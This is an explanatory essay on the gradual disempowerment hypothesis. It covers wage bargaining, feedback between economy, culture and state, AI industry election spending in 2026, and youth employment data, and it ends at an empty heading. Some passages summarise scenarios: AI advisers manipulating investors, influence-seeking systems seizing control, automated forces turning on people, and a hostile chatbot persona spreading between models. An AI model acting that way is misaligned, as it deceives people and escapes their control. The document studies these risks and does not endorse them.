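# Gradual disempowerment: how people lose leverage to firms and automated systems

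## What leverage is and how it can shrink

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as machines take over work and decisions that those systems now need people for. Companies and governments could bring this about through a long series of ordinary choices, such as buying software that does a job more cheaply, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the hypothesis in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. By October 2026, CBS News had covered it for general readers in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

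Some of the influence people have over large systems is explicit. They use it deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. The rest is implicit, and exists because the systems cannot run without people. A government that needs clerks to process its orders and taxpayers to fund them has to keep enough of those people willing to cooperate, even if it holds no elections. Automating the clerks' work weakens that constraint without changing anyone's right to vote, so a count of formal rights can miss the change that the hypothesis describes.

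Leverage is a person's ability to get better terms because the other side needs their work, money, attention or consent. How much leverage someone has depends largely on each side's outside options, meaning what each would get if it refused the deal.

### How a machine can cut pay without taking the job

Economists often model pay with a bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Two sides who can both gain from a deal settle on the terms that maximise the product of their gains, with each side measuring its gain from its own outside option. Applied to wages, as Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, apply it, this reduces to a short formula:

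wage = worker's outside option + worker's share × surplus

surplus = value of the work − worker's outside option − firm's outside option

The surplus is what the two sides gain by dealing with each other instead of walking away. The worker's share is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects everything else that affects bargaining strength, such as being able to wait. The hourly figures below are invented for illustration and assume the two sides split the surplus evenly.

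| | No machine | Machine available | Machine available, worse jobs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the work | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Worker's outside option | $12 | $12 | $6 |
| Firm's outside option | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Surplus | $28 | $8 | $14 |
| Wage | $26 | $16 | $13 |

With an even split, the wage is halfway between the least the worker would accept and the most the firm would pay. Without a machine those limits are $12 and $40, so the wage is $26. A machine that would earn the firm $20 an hour lowers the upper limit to $20, because at any higher wage the firm would do better with the machine. The wage falls to $16, even though the firm has replaced nobody. If the machine improved until it would earn the firm $28 an hour, the upper limit would fall to $12, leaving no surplus to split and a wage of $12. In this example, the worker loses more than half of the original pay before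 the firm has any reason to let anyone go.

Many labour-market models rule this effect out by setting the value of the firm's outside option at zero, because firms are assumed to keep opening vacancies until an unfilled one is worth nothing. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a firm that fails to fill a post may automate it later, so cheaper automation makes the empty post more valuable and weakens the applicant's bargaining position. The paper also compares US industries over two decades. Where jobs were more exposed to automation, falling prices for computing equipment were associated with larger falls in real wages, more vacancies and lower unemployment. If machines were simply pushing people out, one would not expect jobs to become easier to find where pay weakened. The evidence is a correlation, and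 it uses computer prices as a proxy for the cost of automation.

*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019), an unpublished working paper, reaches a similar result by a different method. It combines a large US household survey with an index of how easily firms could automate each occupation, and finds that the threat of automation lowers wages even where firms have not adopted the technology. The effect is stronger in labour markets with more union members, as the formula implies. Each extra dollar in the firm's outside option costs the worker their share of that dollar, so workers who had won a larger share lose more.

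The formula does badly on another test. Austria changed its unemployment benefits in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001, each time raising them for only some workers. A higher benefit improves a worker's outside option, and in Austria even people who quit can claim it after a wait. Jäger and colleagues calculate that, under the formula, wages should have risen by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefit. They rose by less than one cent, and the data rule out a rise of more than three. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since surveys suggest that Austrian employees know what benefit they would get. Perhaps the outside option that matters in a pay negotiation is a rival job offer, or perhaps each side threatens to hold out rather than leave.

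The even split is also generous to workers. Across studies of how firms share productivity gains, workers receive about 10 percent on average. With that share, the wage in the illustration would start at $14.80 and fall to $12.80, so both the starting wage and the drop would be much smaller than with an even split. The formula shows where leverage could come from and how it could disappear, but measurement is needed to establish the amounts and which alternatives count.

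The last column of the table shows what happens if machines also reach the other employers in town. The worker's own alternative falls from $12 to $6, and the wage drops again. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a version of this for a whole economy, in which displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs until wages approach the cost of the AI. Firms then gain nothing from automating further, but the people still in work earn little more than it would cost to replace them with AI, and consumers' spending power collapses through low pay instead of job losses.

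Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, applies the same theory to humanity and AI systems as the two parties. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which can be less than it had before the two sides met. A deal can therefore be peaceful and acceptable to both and still leave the weaker side worse off than if the stronger one had never existed. In Mohseni's model, people have leverage over an AI if it depends on something they supply, or if they can impose losses on it that are large relative to what it can produce. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI grows more capable, and defends this assumption but does not derive it. AI's dependence on people need not end if new tasks for them keep appearing.

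### Losing leverage when nobody automates anything

People bargain based on the outside options they believe they have, so underestimating those options can weaken their position as much as lacking them. *Worker Beliefs about Outside Options* (Jäger, Roth and colleagues, 2024) compared what German workers thought they could earn elsewhere with objective benchmarks. Workers whose pay would have changed by 10 percent if they moved expected a change of 1 percent. Those at low-paying firms underestimated wages at other employers, which helps keep them where they are. After learning what similar workers earned, participants revised their beliefs and their plans for job search and negotiation.

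A company with pay records for thousands of people can compare offers that no single worker sees side by side, and it may be able to estimate the lowest offer a given person will accept. In the illustration, a firm that knew about the $12 could offer $13 to a worker who had no idea the work was worth $40, and expect the worker to accept. The job and the alternatives are the same at $13 as at $26, and the offer is lower only because the firm knows more than the worker.

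Leverage also shrinks when leaving means giving up contacts or customers. This problem is most familiar on platforms, which are companies that connect two or more groups and set the terms on which they deal, as Uber does for drivers and passengers. Suppose a seller has two thousand good reviews on one online marketplace. A rival site may charge lower fees, but if the reviews can't be transferred, the seller starts there with none. Someone who quits a social network likewise loses touch with the people who stay. If all the users moved together, they would lose very little, but they have no easy way to arrange it. Each person's outside option therefore stays poor even where several services compete, and counting competitors overstates how free people are to leave.

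People can also lose leverage when someone else picks the options they see, because an alternative they never see does not improve their bargaining position. Search engines, shopping sites and AI assistants let users choose, but only show them a handful of results out of thousands, and the companies behind them design the ranking. Telling workers what others earn can correct a mistaken belief about pay. A slanted list of results is harder to correct with information, because people would often look for that information through the same search engine or assistant.

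### Richer with less say

People can lose leverage without becoming poor. In relative disempowerment, they stay well off but have less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs. The relative kind could feel like progress. If automation also halved all prices, the worker whose wage fell from $26 to $16 could buy what used to cost $32. The worker would be richer but would have much less to bargain with the next time the firm changed its terms.

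*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the extreme form of this, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence. People could still hold formal authority after such a loss. The paper concedes that deciding whether this has happened involves a value judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Mohseni offers a comparison from biology. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have survived inside their hosts but lost their independence, because the host's nucleus now holds most of the genes they once carried and so controls them. People disagree about whether a comfortable human future on such terms would be a catastrophe, and *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the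 careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, allows that some versions could look like a utopia.

Both kinds of disempowerment differ from a sudden AI takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals turn on the people who run them and seize control. Preventing a takeover largely means aligning AI, that is, making it do what some stated party wants. 80,000 Hours stresses that gradual disempowerment could continue even if alignment succeeded and AI systems followed the directions of the companies and governments that deploy them. The gradual scenario is easier to imagine, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, openly or not.

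The line between gradual disempowerment and a takeover by force can blur in the later stages. One reader of an early gradual scenario objected that people assumed it involved no robot armies, when by that stage every effective army would be robotic. A society that had slowly handed its police and military over to automated systems would struggle to defend itself if those systems later failed or turned against it.

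### Where the idea came from

That early scenario was Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the usual picture of a malicious machine taking its creators by surprise was probably wrong. He described two other ways things could go badly if developers failed to align AI with what its operators intend. In the first, "going out with a whimper", machines use trial and error to get very good at achieving goals that are easy to measure, and society drifts towards those goals. Police forces reduce reported crime, which is easier to measure than actual crime. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, and their advisers manipulate them into believing that they are using the money to change the world. People do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. The second,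 "going out with a bang", is closer to a takeover. Systems that happen to seek influence gain it by being useful, until a shock sets off failures from which people cannot recover.

Christiano wrote that none of these concerns was new. In 2016, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander had described an "ascended economy", a network of companies that trade with one another without humans and gradually stop serving human values. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, built on that idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his scenario, software first helps managers and then replaces them, and firms that hold back from automating fall behind. The automated companies form a "production web" that needs no human input. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. Eventually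 the companies use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and people's relative disempowerment becomes absolute.

Critch told several versions of the story with the roles changed. In one, software replaces engineers before managers; in another, the banks automate to keep pace instead of dropping out. The outcome barely changes, which is what Critch meant to show, because competitive pressure drives it whichever company takes which step. Correcting or shutting down one company or one AI system would therefore not be enough to prevent it. These thought experiments show that such a path is coherent, but not how likely it is.

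In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) expected people who had become economically useless to lose their bargaining power in social and political life as well. They used a mathematical model of conflict to ask why so few people resist. Part of their answer is that people whose work is safe for now don't see the artists and writers already losing income as allies. They called the step from economic to political weakness "reasonable to anticipate" but did not develop the point. Kulveit and colleagues took it up two years later, arguing that a loss of influence in the economy, in culture or in the state would speed up the loss in the other two.

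## The argument that the loss of influence feeds itself

Kulveit and colleagues put the long version of their argument online in January 2025 and presented it as a position paper that July at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. It makes six core claims, the last of which is the conclusion. Several describe what would happen if large social systems came to need people less. Kulveit and colleagues argue separately that this will happen, and adding that claim as premise 3 gives the following argument.

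1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, and the systems cannot run without people's work and thinking.
3. Firms, governments and individuals will have strong reasons to hand that work and thinking over to AI.
4. The less a system needs people, the weaker both kinds of influence become, so its results can drift away from what people want.
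5. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
6. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.

The conclusion is that people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes if the drift goes far enough, especially if it happens in several systems at once. They might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

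Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that even the worst regimes needed people, which left people with some influence and eventually brought down systems that could not meet basic needs. They don't say that today's institutions are just, and they mention slavery-like markets, seized property and genocide as things such institutions have produced.

A decline in influence also falls short of a catastrophe. If wages fell while elections still worked, people could vote for higher benefits. If a government stopped listening, people with savings and a free press could organise against it. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on premise 6, which is meant to rule out these remedies.

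### Four pressures to adopt AI

Competition is the most familiar pressure. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become better and faster than managers at choosing investments, running supply chains and allocating resources. As in Critch's scenario, firms that kept people in charge would fall behind, so their owners could have to give these decisions to AI even if they regretted doing so.

AI is also cheap to copy. A human expert takes years to train, and nobody can duplicate one. Once an AI system can do the expert's job, a firm can run a thousand copies day and night, in any country, for the price of the computing power. So investors have a reason to prefer businesses that grow by adding computers over those that need to hire.

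The law also treats human and machine labour differently. Employers have to respect minimum wages and safety standards for their workers, and in many countries they pay social security contributions on top of wages. Suppose a worker costs a firm $20 an hour in wages and $3 in contributions. A machine at $22 an hour costs more than the worker's wage, but switching to it saves the firm a dollar an hour. In early 2025, "Gradual Disempowerment" could describe AI as operating in a regulatory vacuum. That is less true now that New York, for example, has an AI safety law, but a safety law does not make firms pay social security contributions on a machine's hours.

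The remaining pressure can start before AI is in use. A student who expects AI to take over translation has less reason to spend five years learning a language, and an agency that expects the same has less reason to train beginners. If enough of them act on this forecast, good translators become scarce and the case for using AI gets stronger. This is a small feedback loop that operates entirely within the economy.

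Governments could do more about some of these pressures than others. A parliament could close the payroll gap by changing the tax code and could subsidise training, though students might still doubt they would find jobs. Cheap copying comes from the technology itself, and a country that shielded its firms from competition at home would still face competition from abroad. All four arguments rest on incentives, so they give reasons to expect adoption but don't show how fast it will happen or where it will stop.

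### What dependence on people has prevented

Markets serve consumers because consumers have money, and most consumers have money because they work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and that payments for labour have stayed at around 60 percent of it for more than a century. Someone in a rich city can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas wanted to earn a living, and those workers spend their pay on things that other people make. If AI does the work, the money no longer goes mainly to workers. Unless it reaches them some other way, firms have less reason to make what they want.

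Workers also restrain the economy by refusing to work. An industry that most people find repugnant may have to pay more for staff or hire less capable people, and AI workers would remove that disadvantage. They would also weaken strikes, since a firm could keep operating without the strikers.

Neither rising pay nor economic growth would show that people were safe. In a simplified projection in the paper, wages grow as machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them. The paper also describes a hypothetical economy that booms by every usual measure while most of its activity goes into things no person asked for, such as ever larger computing infrastructure for AI systems to use.

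Culture depends on people in a less obvious way. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as competing to spread from person to person. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and methods of settling disputes do, while others exploit human weaknesses. But even harmful beliefs need living believers, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their communities fail. This has limited how destructive a lasting ideology can be. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat content could keep such an ideology in circulation however much it harmed people.

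Speed adds to the danger, because societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds, and AI could produce new variants faster than people learn to recognise them. These variants could also be hard to refuse. An AI companion can offer more patience and affection than most people get from one another, and once much of social life depends on such systems, people who avoid them would lose as much as those who quit a social network.

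In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another without anyone planning it. It is weak evidence for a culture that no longer depends on people, because people did most of the sharing and the harm was slight.

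States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly to argue that this need pushed governments towards public education and wider political rights, since an economy needs skilled workers and an army needs motivated recruits. Even a dictatorship needs police officers who will obey, so it cannot treat the people they come from too badly.

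AI could loosen this dependence in several ways. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, which would leave governments somewhat like oil states. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could replace people who might have refused an order, and could help a government stop a protest before it grew. Software that drafts and interprets laws would leave less room for officials' judgement, and might produce laws too complicated for anyone to follow without more software. Governments would also face pressure to accept these changes, because their rivals would be making them, automated administration would be cheaper, and software that does as its operators intend doesn't take bribes or build a faction.

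### How failure spreads between systems

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the economy, culture and the state would hold one another in check well enough. People usually expect them to do so. States regulate markets, for instance, and public opinion restrains governments.

The links between systems carry harmful influence as readily as good influence. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape both government policy and attitudes to smoking. Governments have seized their citizens' resources and used their control of information to justify doing so. A change in public mood can make it hard for a harmful industry to recruit, but prejudice can also keep a whole group out of good jobs. An industry that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising that made it easier to replace more of them.

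Using one system to protect people from another can also make them more vulnerable to the system that protects them. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People would avoid poverty, but the government could threaten to cut their payments, and they would no longer have taxes to withhold in response. Similarly, if the state regulated AI-made culture to protect citizens from manipulation, officials would gain power over what people read about the government. Giving voters more direct control over the state would restrain officials, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to any influence AI already had on public opinion.

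The shifted burden is a drawback of these policies, but it doesn't show that people would be better off without them. A person with a state income and a weakened vote has more to bargain with than someone with only the weakened vote. How serious the drawback is depends on how well elections work once the government no longer needs its voters' taxes, and the argument about burdens can't establish that.

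The last reason is that the same incentives act on every system. Companies want AI for profit, states want it for economic and military strength, and some people in relationships with chatbots are trying to reduce the stigma. None of them needs to be following a shared plan. Checks and balances work best when one part fails while the others are sound, so they protect less when the same incentives weaken every part at once.

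Strictly speaking, shared incentives are a common cause, not feedback. The same pressure could make both the economy and the state decline even if neither affected the other.

### Self-reinforcing and runaway losses

A loss can feed itself and still come to a stop. A small model shows when it would. Let e be the economic influence that people lose and p the political influence, both in points on an invented scale, and suppose that:

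e = a + b·p

p = c·e

Here a is the economic loss that automation causes directly. Each point of political loss adds b points of economic loss, and each point of economic loss adds c points of political loss. Putting the second equation into the first gives e = a + bc·e, and therefore:

e = a/(1 − bc), as long as bc is below 1

The product bc is the strength of the feedback. With a = 10 and bc = 0.5, the direct loss of 10 leads through politics to further economic losses of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20. With bc = 0.9, the further losses shrink much more slowly, from 9 to 8.1 to about 7.3, and the total approaches 100. Both losses are self-reinforcing, but a runaway loss requires a bc of 1 or more, so that each round adds at least as much as the one before. It would stop only when people had no influence left to lose, or when something outside the model intervened.

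| Feedback strength (bc) | Economic loss after four rounds of feedback | Final economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 61 | No limit |

Someone living through the process would see only the early rounds. After four rounds, the loss is 41 at a feedback strength of 0.9 and 50 at a strength of 1. That gap would be easy to miss in real economic or political data, even though the loss eventually levels off at 0.9 but not at 1. The top row describes feedback that works in people's favour. If those who lose income organise in response and gain political influence, c is negative and the final loss is smaller than the direct one.

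These equations are an illustration and do not come from Kulveit and colleagues, whose section on mutual reinforcement does not estimate how strong the feedback is. Their reasons support the idea that the loss of influence could reinforce itself, but do not establish that it would become a runaway process.

Shared incentives enter the model separately, as a direct political loss added to the one that economic weakness causes. If b = 0.5 and c = 1, the feedback has a strength of 0.5. Adding a direct political loss of 10 then raises the final economic loss from 20 to 30 without changing the strength of the feedback. So people could lose a great deal even with weak feedback if the pressure on each system were large enough.

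In the model, whenever bc is below 1, removing the direct loss eventually brings the total loss back to zero. The effectively irreversible loss that Kulveit and colleagues warn of would therefore need some further mechanism. Perhaps people would no longer have the skills to take the work back, or the legal means to reclaim decisions, by the time they wanted to.

### AI companies' money in the 2026 US elections

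The link from economic power to political power is one of the easiest to observe, because US law makes companies disclose much of what they spend on political influence. If the argument is right, an industry with a growing share of the economy should be turning some of its money into such influence.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review of official disclosures by the watchdog group POGO. The AI developers are catching up with older technology companies. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent roughly what they had in previous years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene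 pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter.

Much larger sums went into the November midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on a US campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites figures from a public tracker showing that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Donations were higher, at over $180 million including gifts to groups that don't have to name their donors, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on political money.

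The industry spent this money on both sides of the debate over regulation. The Leading the Future network, whose main donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its rival, Public First, is backed by Anthropic and favours stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it went on elections. Public First's spending shows that an AI safety campaigner quoted by POGO was exaggerating in complaining that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

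The two networks opposed each other in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million in support of Bores. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear success for the opponents of regulation.

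After that, the networks became more cautious. In late October, Sledge compared spending records with independent race ratings and found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts attributed this to public anger about data centres and the threat to jobs. The most the AI groups spent on a competitive November race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used the spending to attack her as "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

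Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine of twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. Most of the $250 million in the title came from the crypto industry.

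Election results like these are a poor guide to influence because they can overstate or understate it. Fairshake, the crypto network whose methods the AI groups copied, could advertise a success rate of about 92 percent. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Donors may still gain gratitude or access by backing candidates who are sure to win, and a legislator who watched the campaign against Bores might decide to leave AI alone. Election results would not show either effect, or what lobbying achieves. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's earlier donations around President Trump's return to office brought it clear policy benefits, but the administration may have wanted the same policies anyway.

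AI money is flowing into politics, so the link exists, but in 2026 it was weak wherever it could be measured. The votes on data centres suggest that economic worries can also work in people's favour by making them more politically active. These votes don't test the later stages of the argument. Voters were able to defeat candidates backed by AI money while most voters still had jobs and incomes, and the argument is about what happens when most don't.

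### Could the systems keep one another on course?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, raised an objection in rough notes on the paper and the discussion that followed. He argued that the economy, culture and the state start out serving people reasonably well, and asked why, if they reinforce one another, they wouldn't reinforce what is good about them.

Davidson thought that if people still had most of the money, perhaps because they owned the machines, they would decide what kind of culture found an audience, even if AI produced nearly all of it. People who fell for manipulative content would visibly do badly, while those who chose better would gain status and others would copy them. Davidson also thought a gradual process would give people time to see the problem and respond, with AI's help.

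One of the paper's co-authors agreed that culture and the economy are tightly connected, but saw no reason both could not go wrong. This co-author worried most about the spread of the idea that people should hand over as much power to AI as they can, as quickly as they can. That idea could catch on while people were still well off, and it would weaken their wish to use whatever power they had.

Another reply from the authors' side disputed that money controls culture. Economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely shapes what people want. The reply gave the example of anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence right-wing debate in the US and even Elon Musk's views. Davidson found this interesting but thought the comparison imperfect, because people would own or control the AI systems that produced the content.

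Someone else in the discussion gave the example of the French court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire even though his ideas threatened it, because no writer on its side was as witty. AI might end that kind of scarcity. If 1 percent of the spending on content could produce material about as engaging as the rest, people could hear the case for keeping human control even if its opponents paid for the other 99 percent. Economic power would then have less influence on culture. This assumes that people would still come across that material, which depends on who runs the feeds.

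Davidson did not claim the good direction was guaranteed, and accepted that competition alone could push culture towards handing over control. The remaining disagreement was about how likely this is if AI systems do what their users want and do not seek power for themselves.

The systems may start out working well for people and still get worse, because feedback amplifies a change in either direction. In the equations above, with a feedback strength of 0.5, a direct gain of 10 becomes a gain of 20, and a direct loss of 10 becomes a loss of 20. Anyone who expects the systems to keep working well for people has to think either that the initial change will favour people or that people will resist if it doesn't, as they did over data centres. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that the initial change goes against people in every system and outweighs their resistance. Their evidence is the list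 of incentives to adopt AI, but an incentive to use AI works against people only if using it reduces their influence.

### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues would first measure the problem. Statistics agencies could report AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. Researchers could track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how much widely read or watched content people still create. The complexity of new laws could roughly indicate whether citizens can still understand them. Kulveit and colleagues also want early warnings of feedback between systems, which could come from tracking the use of AI in lobbying. These measurements would begin to show how strong the feedback is, which their argument does not estimate.

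Other measures would limit AI's influence directly. Governments could require that people make certain critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, or tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation in important sectors. But the more profit a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI might fall behind one that didn't. The authors expect such limits to delay the loss of human influence at best, and think even that would take international coordination. A tax that pays for people's incomes would also shift some of the burden onto the state, which is the problem they identify earlier.

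A third group of proposals would strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, a requirement that AI output in fields such as law and science be understandable to people, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. Better forecasting tools could also help people see where a policy is leading while they can still change it. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that more direct control is not always safer, because a government that followed every shift in public opinion would be easier to control by influencing culture.

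The paper's most ambitious proposal is research into ecosystem alignment, its term for ways to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems working for human interests. Aligning each AI system separately would not achieve this. The paper suggests borrowing from ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems, but says nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

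## Could ownership and loyal AI protect people?

People who no longer earned a wage could still own shares, land or a stake in the machines that replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues disagree with their critics about whether owning these would preserve people's influence, but both sides assume that income will move from work to capital.

Economists track that movement with the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. The US labour share has held steady through electrification and the spread of computers, so anyone who expects it to collapse has to explain why AI would be different.

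### Why wages could rise before they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages could change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. They treat work as a collection of tasks of varying complexity and assume that machines become able to do the simpler ones first. Wages then depend on how fast automation takes tasks away from people compared with how fast investment adds machines that make the remaining human tasks more valuable.

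A stripped-down version of the model shows how the race can turn. Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. If an economy needs all its tasks done and can't easily make up for too little of one with more of another, its output could take this form:

output = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

wage = ((1 − a) × output / L)²

The wage is what one more worker would add to output. The amounts of machinery below are invented.

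| Tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 67% |
| 70% | 6 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 52% |
| 90% | 12 | 12.9 | 1.7 | 13% |
| 100% | 20 | 21.0 | 1.0 | 5% |

Between the first two rows, people lose two-fifths of their tasks, yet the wage rises by about 70 percent because three times as many machines are producing the things that human work complements. After that, people crowd into too few tasks and the wage falls. In the last row, workers and machines are interchangeable, so output equals their combined number and a worker earns what one more machine would add. The economy now produces almost eight times as much as in the first row but pays workers only a little over half what it did then. The labour share starts falling while the wage is still rising, so it gives an earlier warning than the wage does.

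Wages collapse in only some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios. If human tasks can be indefinitely complex and automation is slow enough, there is always work left for people and wages can rise forever.

Some economists expect people to keep useful work even if AI becomes better at everything, because of comparative advantage. They argue that an AI system busy with one job can't do another, so it makes economic sense to leave people the jobs where AI's lead over them is smallest. Jan Kulveit's essay *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* points out that an employer can start another copy of the AI. A person's work is then worth no more than the cost of running that copy. Kulveit argues that comparative advantage could still hold with human labour priced at one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage.

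### Who is losing work in 2026

The most detailed US evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of ADP clients from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these clients had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

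They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations, though the sample leaves out firms that closed, so it probably overstates growth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

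The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them. Base pay has hardly changed. In the bargaining example at the start, the threat of being replaced by a machine lowered the wage before the firm replaced anyone, whereas here jobs fell first. This is only weak evidence against the bargaining theory, because base pay excludes bonuses and shares, and people who never got an offer have no pay to measure.

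Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. But the gap, which was 15 percent in July 2025, kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms.

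Similarly, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts are also ending, which leaves firms with fewer posts to refill and might explain some of the drop in hiring. Firms that report using AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment.

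In November 2026, however, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. A poor job market for beginners in general could also reduce youth hiring, but that explanation fits the US less well, since young people's employment grew there in jobs less exposed to AI. The US and Canadian findings may differ partly because the US gap is in the number of people employed, while the Canadian result is about hiring.

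DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury, concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. In a survey of some 7,000 French firms that Genre and Parpais reported on in spring 2026, the firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

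These studies count jobs and hires. A hiring slump among people in their early twenties would barely change labour's share of income, so the large shift from work to capital is still a forecast.

### Living off capital

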